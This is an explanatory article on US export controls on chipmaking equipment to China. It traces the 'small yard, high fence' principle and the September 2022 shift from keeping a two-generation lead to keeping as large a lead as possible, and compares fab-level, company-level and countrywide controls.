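# "Small Yard, High Fence" and the 2022 Shift from Relative to Maximal Leads in US Chip Equipment Controls

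## What does it mean to restrict chipmaking equipment by fab, by company or by country?

Since 2018 the United States has restricted selling China the machines that make computer chips. One principle that has shaped the policy is "small yard, high fence", which means controlling few technologies but controlling them strictly. Another influence is how far ahead American officials want to stay. They used to aim for a relative lead of a couple of chip generations, so China could buy better machines as the most advanced chips improved. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that aim for advanced chips and said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

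Neither idea settles whether to deny a machine to one factory, one company or everyone in China. Understanding that choice requires some knowledge of chip factories and export licences.

### Fabs, nodes and machines

A fab is a factory that makes chips. Its machines build each chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. They coat the wafer, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern in, add thin films, clean the surface, measure the result and repeat the steps for the next layer. A typical fab has about 1,200 multimillion-dollar machines, costs about $10 billion and takes three to five years to build, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. Some fabs belong to firms that design their own chips, such as Intel. Others are foundries, which make chips designed by other firms. The best-known foundries are TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China.

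A node, or generation, is a step in manufacturing technology. The industry names nodes for logic chips (processors) in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer nodes, such as 28, 14, 7, 5 and 3 nm. The number is a rough label for how sophisticated a chip is. At each new node, chipmakers pack in more and smaller transistors, the switches that do the computing, so the same work takes less power and space. Cars, household devices, industrial machinery and many weapons still run on mature chips, usually 28 nm or older.

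Machines account for 70 to 80% of the capital spending on an advanced fab, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025). Chris McGuire helped develop US export controls at the White House and the State Department, and wrote this testimony to Congress to argue for stricter ones. His figure comes from Brian Potter's newsletter Construction Physics, which is also the source for the same range in Quartz (2026). The estimate looks about right, since Quartz reports that machinery and equipment make up $11 billion, or roughly 65%, of the $17 billion Samsung has committed to a plant in Taylor, Texas.

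Five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment:

- ASML, in the Netherlands, makes lithography machines, the ones that print the pattern. It has about 83% of that segment.
- Applied Materials, in the United States, makes most kinds of equipment except lithography.
- Lam Research, also American, specialises in etching, deposition (adding the thin films) and cleaning.
- KLA, the third American firm, makes the tools that inspect and measure.
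- Tokyo Electron, in Japan, competes with Applied and Lam across much of their range.

Chinese toolmakers had only 14% of their home market in 2023, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a bipartisan 2025 investigation by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that drew on data from all five companies. Officials call a type of machine a chokepoint tool if China needs it, cannot yet make it, and depends on the United States or its allies for it.

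Lithography is the most frequently discussed chokepoint. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print with very short-wavelength (13.5 nm) light. Only ASML makes them, and its newest model sells for about $380 million. Chipmakers use EUV machines for the most intricate layers of leading-edge chips and deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for the other layers, according to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*. China gets no EUV machines because in 2019 the first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government to withhold them from every Chinese buyer.

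Immersion DUV machines are harder to classify because fabs use them for both mature and advanced chips. They print with a longer wavelength than EUV machines and pass the light through a layer of water to sharpen the image. With one exposure per layer they make mature chips, but a fab can expose the same layer several times to draw finer patterns. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* describes this method as workable down to 7 nm and even 5 nm, at enormous cost, with up to 34 patterning steps at 7 nm. The most advanced fabs need immersion machines too, since even a 3 nm chip from TSMC uses EUV on only a handful of layers. So nobody can tell from an order for an immersion machine alone what sort of chips the buyer plans to make. US officials call such equipment "node-agnostic".

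### How an export licence works

In the United States, the State Department licenses exports of munitions, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Chipmaking equipment is dual-use, so it falls under Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) describes the whole system.

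BIS starts from the Commerce Control List, which describes goods by their technical specifications. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, who will use it and for what purpose. A seller who needs a licence can apply for one, and BIS handles the application under the licensing policy it has published for that control. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can show a good reason to approve, and under a policy of denial, it refuses without that exception.

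How BIS judges licence applications can matter more than whether it requires a licence. In December 2020 it began requiring sellers to apply for licences to supply SMIC, but it presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for nodes of 10 nm and below. It reviewed everything else case by case. Over the next four years, one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110, denied 22, and either returned the rest without action or had yet to decide them. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained these figures, thought it very likely that none of the approved items was advanced equipment.

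The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted SMIC by putting it on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. Under BIS regulations, the list covers "persons or addresses of persons", so an entry can cover a large firm or something much smaller. An entry does not automatically extend to companies that the listed firm owns. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to extend entries to any company in which a listed firm holds at least 50%. It suspended the rule six weeks later, and under its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) the suspension runs until 10 January 2027.

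End-use rules restrict sales by what an item will be used for, without listing companies by name. The one that matters for fabs is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule titled *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. It requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knows that the item will help to make chips at a facility in China that produces advanced ones. A seller who does not know whether a facility makes advanced chips still needs a licence for chipmaking equipment on the control list. The rule also covers transfers inside China, so sending a machine across town to an advanced fab requires a licence, as importing it would. BIS presumes denial for Chinese-owned fabs and approval for fabs in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly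 countries.

The foreign direct product rule can extend US controls to foreign-made goods, such as Dutch or Japanese machines, if they contain US technology or were produced with it. BIS applied the rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024. McGuire considers it nearly impossible to design around because every such tool contains an advanced chip, and nobody can make advanced chips without American technology. However, BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. Most ASML sales to China therefore depend on a Dutch licence rather than an American one.

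### Three scopes of control

A fab-level control, such as the end-use rule just described, depends on which factory will use the equipment or what that factory makes. A company-level control applies to all of a named firm's sites and sometimes to its affiliates. A countrywide control applies to a given item sent anywhere in the country, whoever the buyer is.

The same legal instrument can work at more than one of these scopes. If BIS puts a parent company and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, the control works at company level. If it lists one subsidiary that runs one factory, the effect is a fab-level control. The United States uses all three scopes at once. The scope of a control is also separate from the number of items it covers. The US end-use rule covers every item under US jurisdiction, but only at certain factories, while the countrywide rules cover a few dozen types of tool throughout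 China. A countrywide control on one obscure tool could easily cost a seller less than a fab-level control on everything.

Suppose a Chinese company runs two fabs, one making 28 nm chips for cars and the other making 7 nm processors. For the 28 nm fab, it orders an NXT:1980i, an immersion lithography machine (or "scanner") made by ASML. This scanner suits 28 nm fabs but can also make 7 nm chips.

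Under a fab-level control on advanced production, the sale needs no licence if the seller has established that this fab makes only mature chips. But the company might later move the scanner to its 7 nm fab, or start making 7 nm chips in the fab where the scanner already is. Either would be diversion, which means using equipment at a place or for a purpose other than the one for which its sale was allowed. Diversion breaks the rules, but the rules can be enforced only if someone detects it.

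Under a company-level control, the seller needs a licence from the start because of who the buyer is. The scanner's intended use in making car chips matters only if the licensing policy allows it to be considered. Case-by-case review might well end in approval, as it often did for SMIC, but a presumption of denial would probably block the sale. If the 28 nm fab belongs to a subsidiary that the control does not cover, the restriction on the parent does not affect the order.

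Under a countrywide control, the company's other fab is irrelevant. The scanner needs a licence because it is going to China, and under a policy of denial it stays in the Netherlands. An order from a Chinese firm that has only ever made car chips would also be denied. A ban on new sales does not remove scanners that China bought earlier.

| Control | The order for the 28 nm fab | The same order from an unrelated maker of car chips | What the seller has to establish |
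|---|---|---|---|
| Fab-level | Goes through without a licence | Goes through without a licence | What the fab makes |
| Company-level | Needs a licence; the outcome depends on the licensing policy | Goes through without a licence | Who owns the fab, and whether the control reaches that owner |
| Countrywide, with a policy of denial | Refused | Refused | Whether the machine fits the description on the item list |

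The NXT:1980i has been under a fab-level control, under which the US government required a licence only when the machine was going to certain advanced fabs. In late 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports of the newer NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i to the whole of China. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would prohibit the sale of any immersion DUV machine countrywide, according to the Office of Congressman Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the Dutch government was still calling the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable in November 2026.

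### Ways to measure a lead

People usually argue about whether these controls preserve a technological lead, but they do not always mean the same thing by "lead."

The most common unit for measuring the gap is the generation, counted as the number of nodes between the best chips each side can make. McGuire put China two generations behind the leading firms in 2019 and three behind in November 2025. He put the 2025 gap at five generations when counting from the newest node at which China can make as many chips as it likes, rather than the newest at which it can make any.

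A lead in years can mean how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now, or how long the follower will need to catch up. McGuire estimated that a fab with only Chinese machines could probably get no further than 90 nm, a node that first reached the market in 2004, so China's equipment is about two decades behind by the first measure. For the second, ASML's chief executive forecast that China would need 10 to 15 years to build machines as good as ASML's most advanced, though such forecasts are uncertain. China's lag in chips is shorter than its lag in equipment because its fabs run largely on foreign machines.

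Output is a third measure. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited a US government assessment that Huawei was making no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and an outside analysis that put the number as high as 800,000. The committee expected US companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year. Even the higher Huawei estimate is less than 6% of that figure.

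The lead can also be measured by comparing finished chips. McGuire rated China's best AI chips in late 2025 at 20% of the processing power of the best American ones, and he projected from Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans that this would fall to 4% by the end of 2027. The committee compared Huawei's Ascend 910C with several Nvidia models and found the Nvidia chips two to four times as powerful, so the size of the lead depends partly on which chips are compared.

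These measures don't always move together. If a Chinese fab that already makes 7 nm chips adds twenty immersion scanners, it can make more 7 nm chips, so the lead in output shrinks. But it gets no closer to 5 nm, so the lead in generations stays the same. Performance can also shift without a change of node. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that advanced packaging, which joins several chips into one unit, may let firms get around the controls by grouping chips from mature nodes.

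## Where did "small yard, high fence" come from, and what lead was it meant to keep?

People usually credit "small yard, high fence" to Robert Gates, US defense secretary under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, but he may never have said it. The credit goes back at least to a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay by two think-tank researchers, Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, which also ran in Majalla as *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. Laskai and Sacks urged the government to take what Gates "once termed" a small yard, high fence approach, but gave no date or place for his remark.

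The most likely occasion for Gates to have used the phrase is a speech on export controls in April 2010. In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates (2010) called for "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". The idea is the same, but the words "small yard, high fence" don't appear in the transcript, which includes the questions afterwards. He could have used them on another day. *Gates opening in China fence*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, instead credits Sacks with creating the phrase in 2018, which fits the transcript better. But the article also says the phrase was first used about US-China relations in early 2021, more than two years after the essay, so it isn't a very careful history either.

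The fence metaphor dates back to at least 1995, when a National Research Council committee advised the Department of Energy, in *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification*, to build "high fences around narrow areas". The committee meant very strict secrecy for a few sharply defined nuclear subjects and little or none for the subjects around them. Abramson's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* reports that by 2010 people often described the Obama administration's plan for export controls as "higher fences around fewer items", and it traces parts of the plan to a 2009 National Academy of Sciences study. Gates had co-chaired the committee behind that study until he became defense secretary in December 2006. Most plausibly, Gates helped to popularise an existing idea, and Laskai and Sacks, or someone they had heard, reworded it as "small yard, high fence".

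### Gates's case for a shorter list

Gates started from the limits of what the government could monitor. In 1982 he became the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, and his job included tracking prohibited transfers of American technology. The list of controlled technologies was too long for the agency to monitor. Staff spent their time on things anyone could buy at Radio Shack, an electronics chain, and this undercut their work on the items that mattered. The complaint was already familiar in Washington. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) identified five basic faults in how the country drew up its control lists, and the first was that almost nothing limited the number of items that defence and intelligence agencies could get added to them.

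Gates saw the same waste in licensing. Exporters had filed tens of thousands of applications to sell to countries in the European Union and NATO, and the government approved well over 95% of them. It also required separate licences for many parts of equipment whose export it had already approved, including the latches and lug nuts of an F-16 fighter. Gates wanted officials to stop reviewing the easy 95% and work on the other 5%. He did not mention China. The easy cases were easy mainly because the buyers were allies, so exempting them would free up staff without removing any items from the list controlled for China.

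He proposed one control list with several tiers. The top tier would hold the "crown jewels", the technologies behind America's military advantage, and above all those that no foreign company or government could duplicate. Exporters would get quick approval for items that had no significant military impact or used widely available technology. Items would "cascade" to a lower tier as they became less sensitive. Under the existing system, officials found the list so hard to amend that an item might never get a lighter control, however ordinary it had become. Cascading is important to the principle because the list would soon grow long if officials added new technologies and never released old ones.

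Gates also wanted a single list of banned buyers, which officials could add to at any time if they had reasonable cause to believe a buyer was acting against US security. The slogan covers only his short list of items, not this open-ended list of buyers.

He also thought the United States could not build the fence alone. During the Cold War, Western allies had used a committee called CoCom to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. Gates said this consensus had "completely collapsed", and he hoped a simpler American system would win some partners back.

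Congress showed limited interest in the proposals, and a congressional source told Abramson that legislators regarded them as only a "study" for the time being. The single licensing agency that Gates wanted was never created, and the State and Commerce Departments still divide licensing between them. But the Hinrich Foundation, which works on trade policy, says the US government has generally followed the approach of "higher fences around fewer items" for twenty years.

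### Why Laskai and Sacks wanted a small yard

In 2018, the first Trump administration was considering ways to separate the American and Chinese technology sectors, including visa limits for Chinese students and wider export controls. Laskai and Sacks argued that forcing the two sectors apart would harm the American one. During the space race, they wrote, publicly funded scientists had done most of the work, and Soviet and American technology had developed separately. By 2018, companies, investors and researchers with ties to both countries were doing most of the work.

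For chips, their argument was mostly about money. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel made substantial profits in China and spent much of them on research. Chipmaking equipment suppliers such as Applied Materials kept innovating by working closely with Chinese companies. Blocking sales to China would therefore damage the research that kept American firms ahead. American firms also got useful technology from China. The chip company Xilinx, for example, had just bought DeePhi, a Beijing start-up that specialised in running neural networks on existing hardware.

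So Laskai and Sacks wanted the government to use its defensive powers selectively. They wanted officials to decide which technologies matter most to national security, and to work out where China is furthest behind and so has most reason to steal. Officials would then judge Chinese companies one at a time by their ownership, management and any large contracts with the military. Laskai and Sacks thought that vetting every Chinese investor was practically impossible, and that a rule attempting it would be so crude that it would either stifle useful investment or let bad actors through.

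The revenue argument gets stronger as sales to China grow, and they grew a lot. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, notes that Applied Materials earned about $147 million from fabs in China in 2001, only 2% of its revenue, and that it expected China to provide 20% over the following decade. But officials can't use the revenue argument to decide which sales to refuse, because a dollar earned from a tool for military chips pays for as much research as a dollar from a tool for car chips. Taken alone, the argument favours selling as much as possible, and any limit has to be justified on other grounds.

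### The two-generation lead

In a speech published by the United States Studies Centre, the former US official Emily Kilcrease said that Washington followed a "run faster" strategy in the 2000s and 2010s. American firms would sell worldwide, including in China, and stay ahead by spending the revenue on research. The armed forces would benefit because they bought much of their technology from commercial firms and made up too little of the demand for chips to drive that market themselves. Export controls were a backstop. Officials tried to distinguish civilian from military buyers in China and to let most civilian trade through, as long as they were confident that the United States was staying one to two generations ahead. Kilcrease called this lead the "original conception" of small yard, high fence.

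That is doubtful as a history of the phrase, because neither Gates's speech nor the 2018 essay specifies a number of generations, and officials were aiming for a two-generation lead long before either. It is more convincing as an account of how the ideas fit together, because a fixed lead gives officials a rule for keeping the list short. Suppose the best fabs in the world make 130 nm chips, as they did in 2001, and China must stay two generations behind. The nodes run 250, 180, 130, so China may buy tools for 250 nm. Once the leaders move on to 90 nm, China may buy tools for 180 nm as well, as in Gates's cascade, with the industry's progress setting the pace.

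American officials had been doing something like this without writing it into regulation. In March 2001, Commerce's under secretary for export administration and a senior Defense Department official told GAO that the government used export controls to keep China's chip industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. The published policy was to approve exports to China unless an item would contribute directly and significantly to certain military capabilities, such as electronic warfare or air superiority.

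When GAO circulated a draft of its findings, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all denied that the two-generation lead was US policy. Commerce partly contradicted that denial in its detailed comments, where it acknowledged limiting "certain exports" to two generations behind. It added that it had several times approved more sophisticated equipment for plants in China that American companies wholly owned. Even then, the lead that officials enforced depended partly on who owned the plant.

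In any case, China was less than two generations behind. GAO estimated that the gap had shrunk from 7–10 years (five generations) in 1986 to 2 years or less (one generation). China's most advanced fabs could make 180 nm chips.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the 33-country group that succeeded CoCom, gave its members no power to veto one another's sales, and only the United States was concerned about chipmaking equipment in China. In 1998, for instance, the US government refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a deposition machine to a research institute in Hebei because the institute might divert it to military use. A German company, Aixtron, sold the institute an equivalent machine. When a supplier in one country makes a sale that another country has forbidden, it is called backfilling.

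Foreign chipmakers were also building China's fabs. Of the eight newest major ones, five were joint ventures with foreign companies and three relied entirely on foreign capital. The United States itself denied only 0.4%, by value, of the licences for chipmaking equipment that it reviewed in fiscal years 1997 to 2000.

Approved licences came with conditions. They could set a minimum feature size for a fab's chips, bar it from making certain types of chip and restrict which customers it could supply. These were in effect fab-level controls, but nobody enforced them on site. The American officials responsible for checking had not inspected any chipmaking equipment in China for five years, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspections took place. There were 700 inspections outstanding, and most of those it had allowed were of high-performance computers that the United States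 no longer controlled.

GAO's evidence also raises doubt about whether keeping China two generations behind the commercial leaders would do much to restrict its weapons. The F-22, America's newest fighter at the time, relied on a processor with 800 nm features, at least four generations older than the chips China could already make. A senior Defense Department official gave the opposing view in January 2002, saying that a cutting-edge chip industry would help China to modernise its forces and that better chips would go directly into systems such as advanced radar. The two views could both be right, since a country can need better chips for some weapons and not for others. GAO declined to endorse two generations as the right distance and asked the agencies to do the analysis first. It noted that the government had not completed a study since 1987 of whether China could buy the same equipment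 elsewhere.

### Trusting particular sites

Six years later the gap was still about one generation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) compared SMIC, which was making 65 nm chips, with American companies making 45 nm chips. By then Commerce had begun to focus more on who was buying. In June 2007 it started the Validated End-User programme, which let approved companies in China receive certain controlled items without a licence.

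The permission covered particular sites. A company had to list the items it wanted and the locations that would receive them, and certify that it would use the items only at approved facilities and for civilian purposes. A committee from several departments had to approve each company unanimously, but could withdraw approval by majority vote. Unless withdrawn, the permission did not expire.

Commerce approved the first five companies in October 2007, including three for chipmaking equipment or materials: SMIC, Hua Hong NEC and the Chinese arm of Applied Materials. Commerce officials described such companies as "trusted" customers, but the department put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020.

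Commerce reasoned, much as Gates would in 2010, that if familiar customers needed fewer licences, officials would have more time to examine unfamiliar ones. This relied on knowing that the familiar customers were keeping their promises, and Commerce called on-site reviews critical to that. But it launched the programme without agreeing with China on how to conduct them. In October 2007 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that companies could not host foreign officials for export control investigations without its permission. The Chinese government also asked Washington to approve no more companies until the two sides agreed on terms. In March 2008 the American export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for the reviews. GAO recommended suspending the programme until there were procedures and an agreement.

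Commerce replied that GAO's basic premise was "incorrect". It argued that a 2004 agreement with China already provided for all export control inspections, including those under the new programme. It also said it had general procedures for inspections and needed to tailor the details to each company. It objected to the term "Chinese companies" because two of the five were subsidiaries of American firms, two were joint ventures and one was publicly traded in New York and Hong Kong.

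GAO accepted the point about terminology but little else, and on the evidence available in September 2008 it had the stronger case. The 2004 agreement required companies to get a statement from the Chinese government for their shipments, the sort of paperwork the programme was meant to spare them. Commerce's procedures for choosing which sites to review were still in draft, and it would not show them to GAO. Commerce was probably right that it had a legal route to an inspection, but it had requested only one review by that route, and the two governments had postponed it while they negotiated.

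By then, just one of the three chip companies had received equipment under the programme, which accounted for only about 6% of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China in its first nine months. The programme survived, and Commerce later used it for foreign-owned fabs.

### From habit to proposed policy

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US government body led by the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, proposed making the old practice official. *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express, says the commission recommended a formal policy of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind. Because China could turn to other suppliers, the commission wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to presume denial of licences to sell China advanced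 chipmaking tools. It also proposed $35 billion in grants and funding for chip plants and research, and a 40% investment tax credit for chipmaking tools. A commission official said its first strategy for protecting the lead was to "run faster" than China.

This was the most explicit statement of the relative lead. The commission's co-chair Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, pointed out how fragile that lead was. In remarks that WestExec reproduced, he said that the United States was two generations ahead in hardware such as chips but "110 miles away" from being perhaps two behind, referring to Taiwan, where so many of the chips were made. If China absorbed the island, no export control on equipment could protect a lead that depended on its factories.

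In ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights said that Chinese companies were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. That gap is wider than GAO found in 2002 and 2008, but it stayed steady. Officials may have kept it steady through the old practice. But a country that buys each generation of machines from the same suppliers a few years late would also stay about the same distance behind, whether or not anyone had planned it, so the steady gap doesn't show whether the old practice worked.

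A fixed lead also had critics long before 2021. In the CoCom years, the Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* argued that the size of the West's lead mattered, not just whether it had one. Eighteen months after the commission reported, Sullivan moved US policy in that direction and called the result "small yard, high fence."

### What counts as a small yard?

The phrase doesn't specify whether the yard should be defined by items, technologies, companies or sites. Gates's walls were around items, and many later writers similarly define the yard by technologies. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes it as a narrow set of advanced technologies with military uses, with broader trade continuing outside it. Laskai and Sacks began with technologies but spent much of their essay on how to distinguish between Chinese companies. The Validated End-User programme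 worked through approved sites.

The size of the yard depends heavily on whether one counts technologies, buyers or places. In 2002 exporters needed a licence to send China about 20 kinds of chipmaking equipment and materials, out of about 2,400 items on the control list, so this part of the yard covered very little technology. Yet the requirement applied to buyers throughout China, and over four years the government reviewed licence applications worth nearly $1.6 billion. When Commerce approved SMIC and other buyers in 2007, it reduced the number of buyers and places in the yard but kept all the same technologies.

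Kilcrease judged the yard's size by the importance of the technologies in it rather than their number. The American government itself describes them as fundamental to future prosperity as well as security, so she concluded that the yard is "not so small after all".

Whether the yard's size is measured by places or by technologies affects the choice between fab-level and countrywide controls. A ban on supplying three advanced fabs could be called a small yard if places are counted, however many items it covered, and so could a countrywide ban on one type of scanner if technologies are counted. Neither Gates's speech nor the 2018 essay settles which measure is right.

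## Why did the United States stop aiming for a relative lead in 2022, and has it gone back?

Jake Sullivan abandoned the goal of a relative lead in a speech on technology policy on 16 September 2022. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had set up after his national commission on AI closed, hosted the speech. Eighteen months before the speech, that commission had asked the government to make a two-generation lead its official policy.

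Sullivan told them the opposite. In the prepared text, which the White House published, he said the government had to revisit its "longstanding premise" of keeping only relative advantages in certain key technologies. He described the old approach as a "sliding scale" that required the United States to stay just a couple of generations ahead, and added: "That is not the strategic environment we are in today." For foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". (Memory chips store data.)

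Sullivan did not fully specify which technologies the new aim covered. Earlier in the speech he had singled out computing, biotechnology and clean energy as especially important, but he applied the new aim only to "certain" technologies. Both his examples were chips, though the words "such as" allowed for others. He did not mention chipmaking equipment, although China's progress in chips depended on it, and he did not use the phrase "small yard, high fence" that day. He also gave no test for when a lead is large enough. A two-generation rule lets officials work out which machine to approve next year, whereas the aim of keeping the largest possible lead requires them to judge, sale by sale, whether refusing would widen the gap and what the drawbacks would be.

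Sullivan pointed to Russia as a precedent. After it invaded Ukraine that February, the United States and its allies imposed what he called the most stringent technology restrictions ever placed on a major economy, and Russia was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be more than a preventative tool. If they were "robust, durable, and comprehensive", they could harm adversaries and even degrade their forces over time.

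Russia is a weak guide to China, though. It was at war, which made it easier to unite the allies, and it bought most of its chips abroad, whereas China was buying machines to make its own. The dishwasher story also shows that a country can still arm itself with appliance chips, and the F-22 had already suggested that some good weapons need only old ones.

### Fixed limits before 2022

Officials had been abandoning the sliding scale one case at a time since 2018. That October the Commerce Department added Fujian Jinhua to the Entity List. Jinhua was a state-backed company about to open a memory chip fab, and the American memory maker Micron had accused it of stealing its designs. Commerce argued that Jinhua's output would threaten the survival of American firms that supplied memory chips for military systems. That argument was about competition, so it didn't depend on how many generations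 behind Jinhua was. After the listing, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers and the fab stalled.

The 2019 block on EUV machines was a clearer break. Under a sliding scale, China would get an EUV machine once the leaders had moved on to something better. ASML has since released a newer EUV model, and China still cannot buy the older one.

In December 2020, the United States set a presumption of denial for SMIC at 10 nm and below, which left 14 nm as the best node SMIC could reasonably hope to equip. TSMC had started mass production at 5 nm that year, so 14 nm was three nodes back (14, 10, 7, 5). When TSMC moved to its next node, 3 nm, a sliding scale would have let SMIC buy tools for 10 nm. The October 2022 rules instead tightened the limit. Paul Triolo, who leads on technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, points out in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence”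 Framework* that the rules counted 16/14 nm logic as "advanced", though nobody in the industry thought of it that way by then.

### The reasons officials gave

In September 2022 Sullivan's main reason for dropping the relative lead was that some technologies are "force multipliers", which speed up progress in many other fields. Better computing leads to discoveries across science and also drives military modernisation. If that is right, a country two generations behind in chips falls behind in much else too, and each extra generation of lead is worth having. His other reason was that the United States faced a competitor that was determined to overtake it and would devote "nearly limitless resources" to doing so, which makes a fixed lead unsafe.

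He gave a more military account on 12 October, five days after BIS issued its new rules, saying that the restricted technologies help to develop weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance (White House, 2022). He also adopted the slogan in that speech, saying that people had cited "small yard, high fence" at think tanks for years and "We are now implementing it." He said that chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard, and he listed advanced chipmaking tools among the targets of the new rules, so equipment was now explicitly part of the policy.

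Sullivan's description of the yard kept changing. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), a speech at the Brookings Institution that April, he rejected Beijing's phrase "technology blockade" and said the controls covered a "narrow slice" of technology that could tilt the military balance. That is a stricter test than "foundational", because many technologies are foundational to an economy but could not tilt the military balance.

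He returned to Brookings in October 2024. By then the yard held the most sensitive technologies, those that "will define national security and strategic competition", and strategic competition is a much looser idea than the military balance. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution* (2024), he listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

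- Which sensitive technologies are, or will probably become, foundational to national security?
- Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors will try hardest to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
- Can competitors quickly get a substitute, from their own industry or a third country?
- How broad and deep a coalition could the United States build and sustain around the control?

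He said the yard was small and that the government was not looking to expand it "needlessly". Most of the four questions bear on whether a control would work, and the case for a maximal lead depends on that. None of them is about how far ahead the United States should be.

### How denial changes the gap

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Measure the gap in years, as the time since the leaders were where China is now. Each year the leaders move forward by one year. China moves forward by r years, where r is its pace relative to the leaders. If the gap starts at g₀, then after t years it is

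g(t) = g₀ + (1 − r)t

Suppose that the gap starts at four years. Eight years later it could be any of these:

| China's pace (r) | Gap after 8 years |
|---|---|
| 0 (no progress) | 12 years |
| 0.5 (half the leaders' pace) | 8 years |
| 1 (the same pace) | 4 years |
| 1.25 (a quarter faster) | 2 years |

Under a relative-lead policy, a government sells in order to keep the gap near four years, which should hold r near 1. A government that refuses to sell is betting that r will fall.

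China's rate of advance, r, may not fall for long, because it depends on both foreign machines and China's own toolmakers. Denying China foreign machines cuts the first source at once, but it also gives Chinese fabs a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which then improve. Triolo argues that every Chinese fab cut off from foreign tools becomes an incubator for domestic ones.

Suppose denial halves China's pace for four years, and its own industry then advances at 1.5 times the leaders' pace. The gap grows from four years to six, returns to four by year eight, and closes in year sixteen. With continued sales at r = 1, it would have stayed at four years throughout. On those numbers, someone who thinks the next few years will be decisive, perhaps because of AI, might still choose denial, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades would not.

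The comparison also depends on what r would have been with sales, which may not have been 1. GAO found that the gap narrowed in the fifteen years or so after 1986, when China was buying foreign machines, which implies an r of at least 1.3 and perhaps more than 1.5. After that the gap seems to have been fairly steady. If Sullivan was right that China would now spend almost without limit to catch up, selling might have pushed r above 1 again, and denial would then work better than selling even if it only held China to the leaders' pace.

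So the case for a maximal lead holds only if r is lower with denial than with sales over whatever period matters. The availability of substitutes and the strength of the coalition, which were two of Sullivan's four questions, affect r, but the size of the lead that officials say they want does not. The formula can't show what has happened to China's pace since 2022, which has to be established from evidence.

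### Reinsch's objection

William Reinsch, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under Bill Clinton, was one of the first to object. Within days of the September speech, he complained in CSIS's *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag* that Sullivan had said nothing about what the policy would cost American technology companies. Those companies rely on export revenue, and the government was relying on them for future innovations. Reinsch saw the speech as abandoning the long-standing policy of higher fences around fewer items, and warned that this could take the country "back to the Cold War days". He also doubted that allies who had united against Russia in a crisis would also unite for a long contest with China.

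The formula assumes that the leaders always move at full speed, but Reinsch's revenue objection is that lost sales mean less research, which would slow them down. If their new pace is a share a of the old one, the gap becomes g₀ + (a − r)t. If denial halves China's pace and slows the leaders by a tenth, the gap after eight years is 7.2 years instead of 8, still far more than the 4 years expected if the United States had gone on selling. But if denial only slows China to 0.95 of its old pace, the same loss of research leaves a gap of 3.6 years, smaller than if sales had continued. The objection is therefore strong only against controls that hardly work, and it's a good reason to avoid controlling things that China can easily get elsewhere.

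In the same speech, Sullivan celebrated the CHIPS Act, with its $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. New American fabs need machines too, so they would bring equipment makers some revenue. Sullivan did not claim that this would make up for lost sales in China, and he did not compare the two amounts.

He responded to the Cold War comparison later, noting in 2023 that trade between the two countries had just set a record and saying in 2024 that it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War pattern of almost no trade between rivals. This answers the charge that Washington was cutting off commerce in general, but not the narrower worry about chips, where a control list can grow very long while trade in soybeans and toys continues.

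### How large was "possible"?

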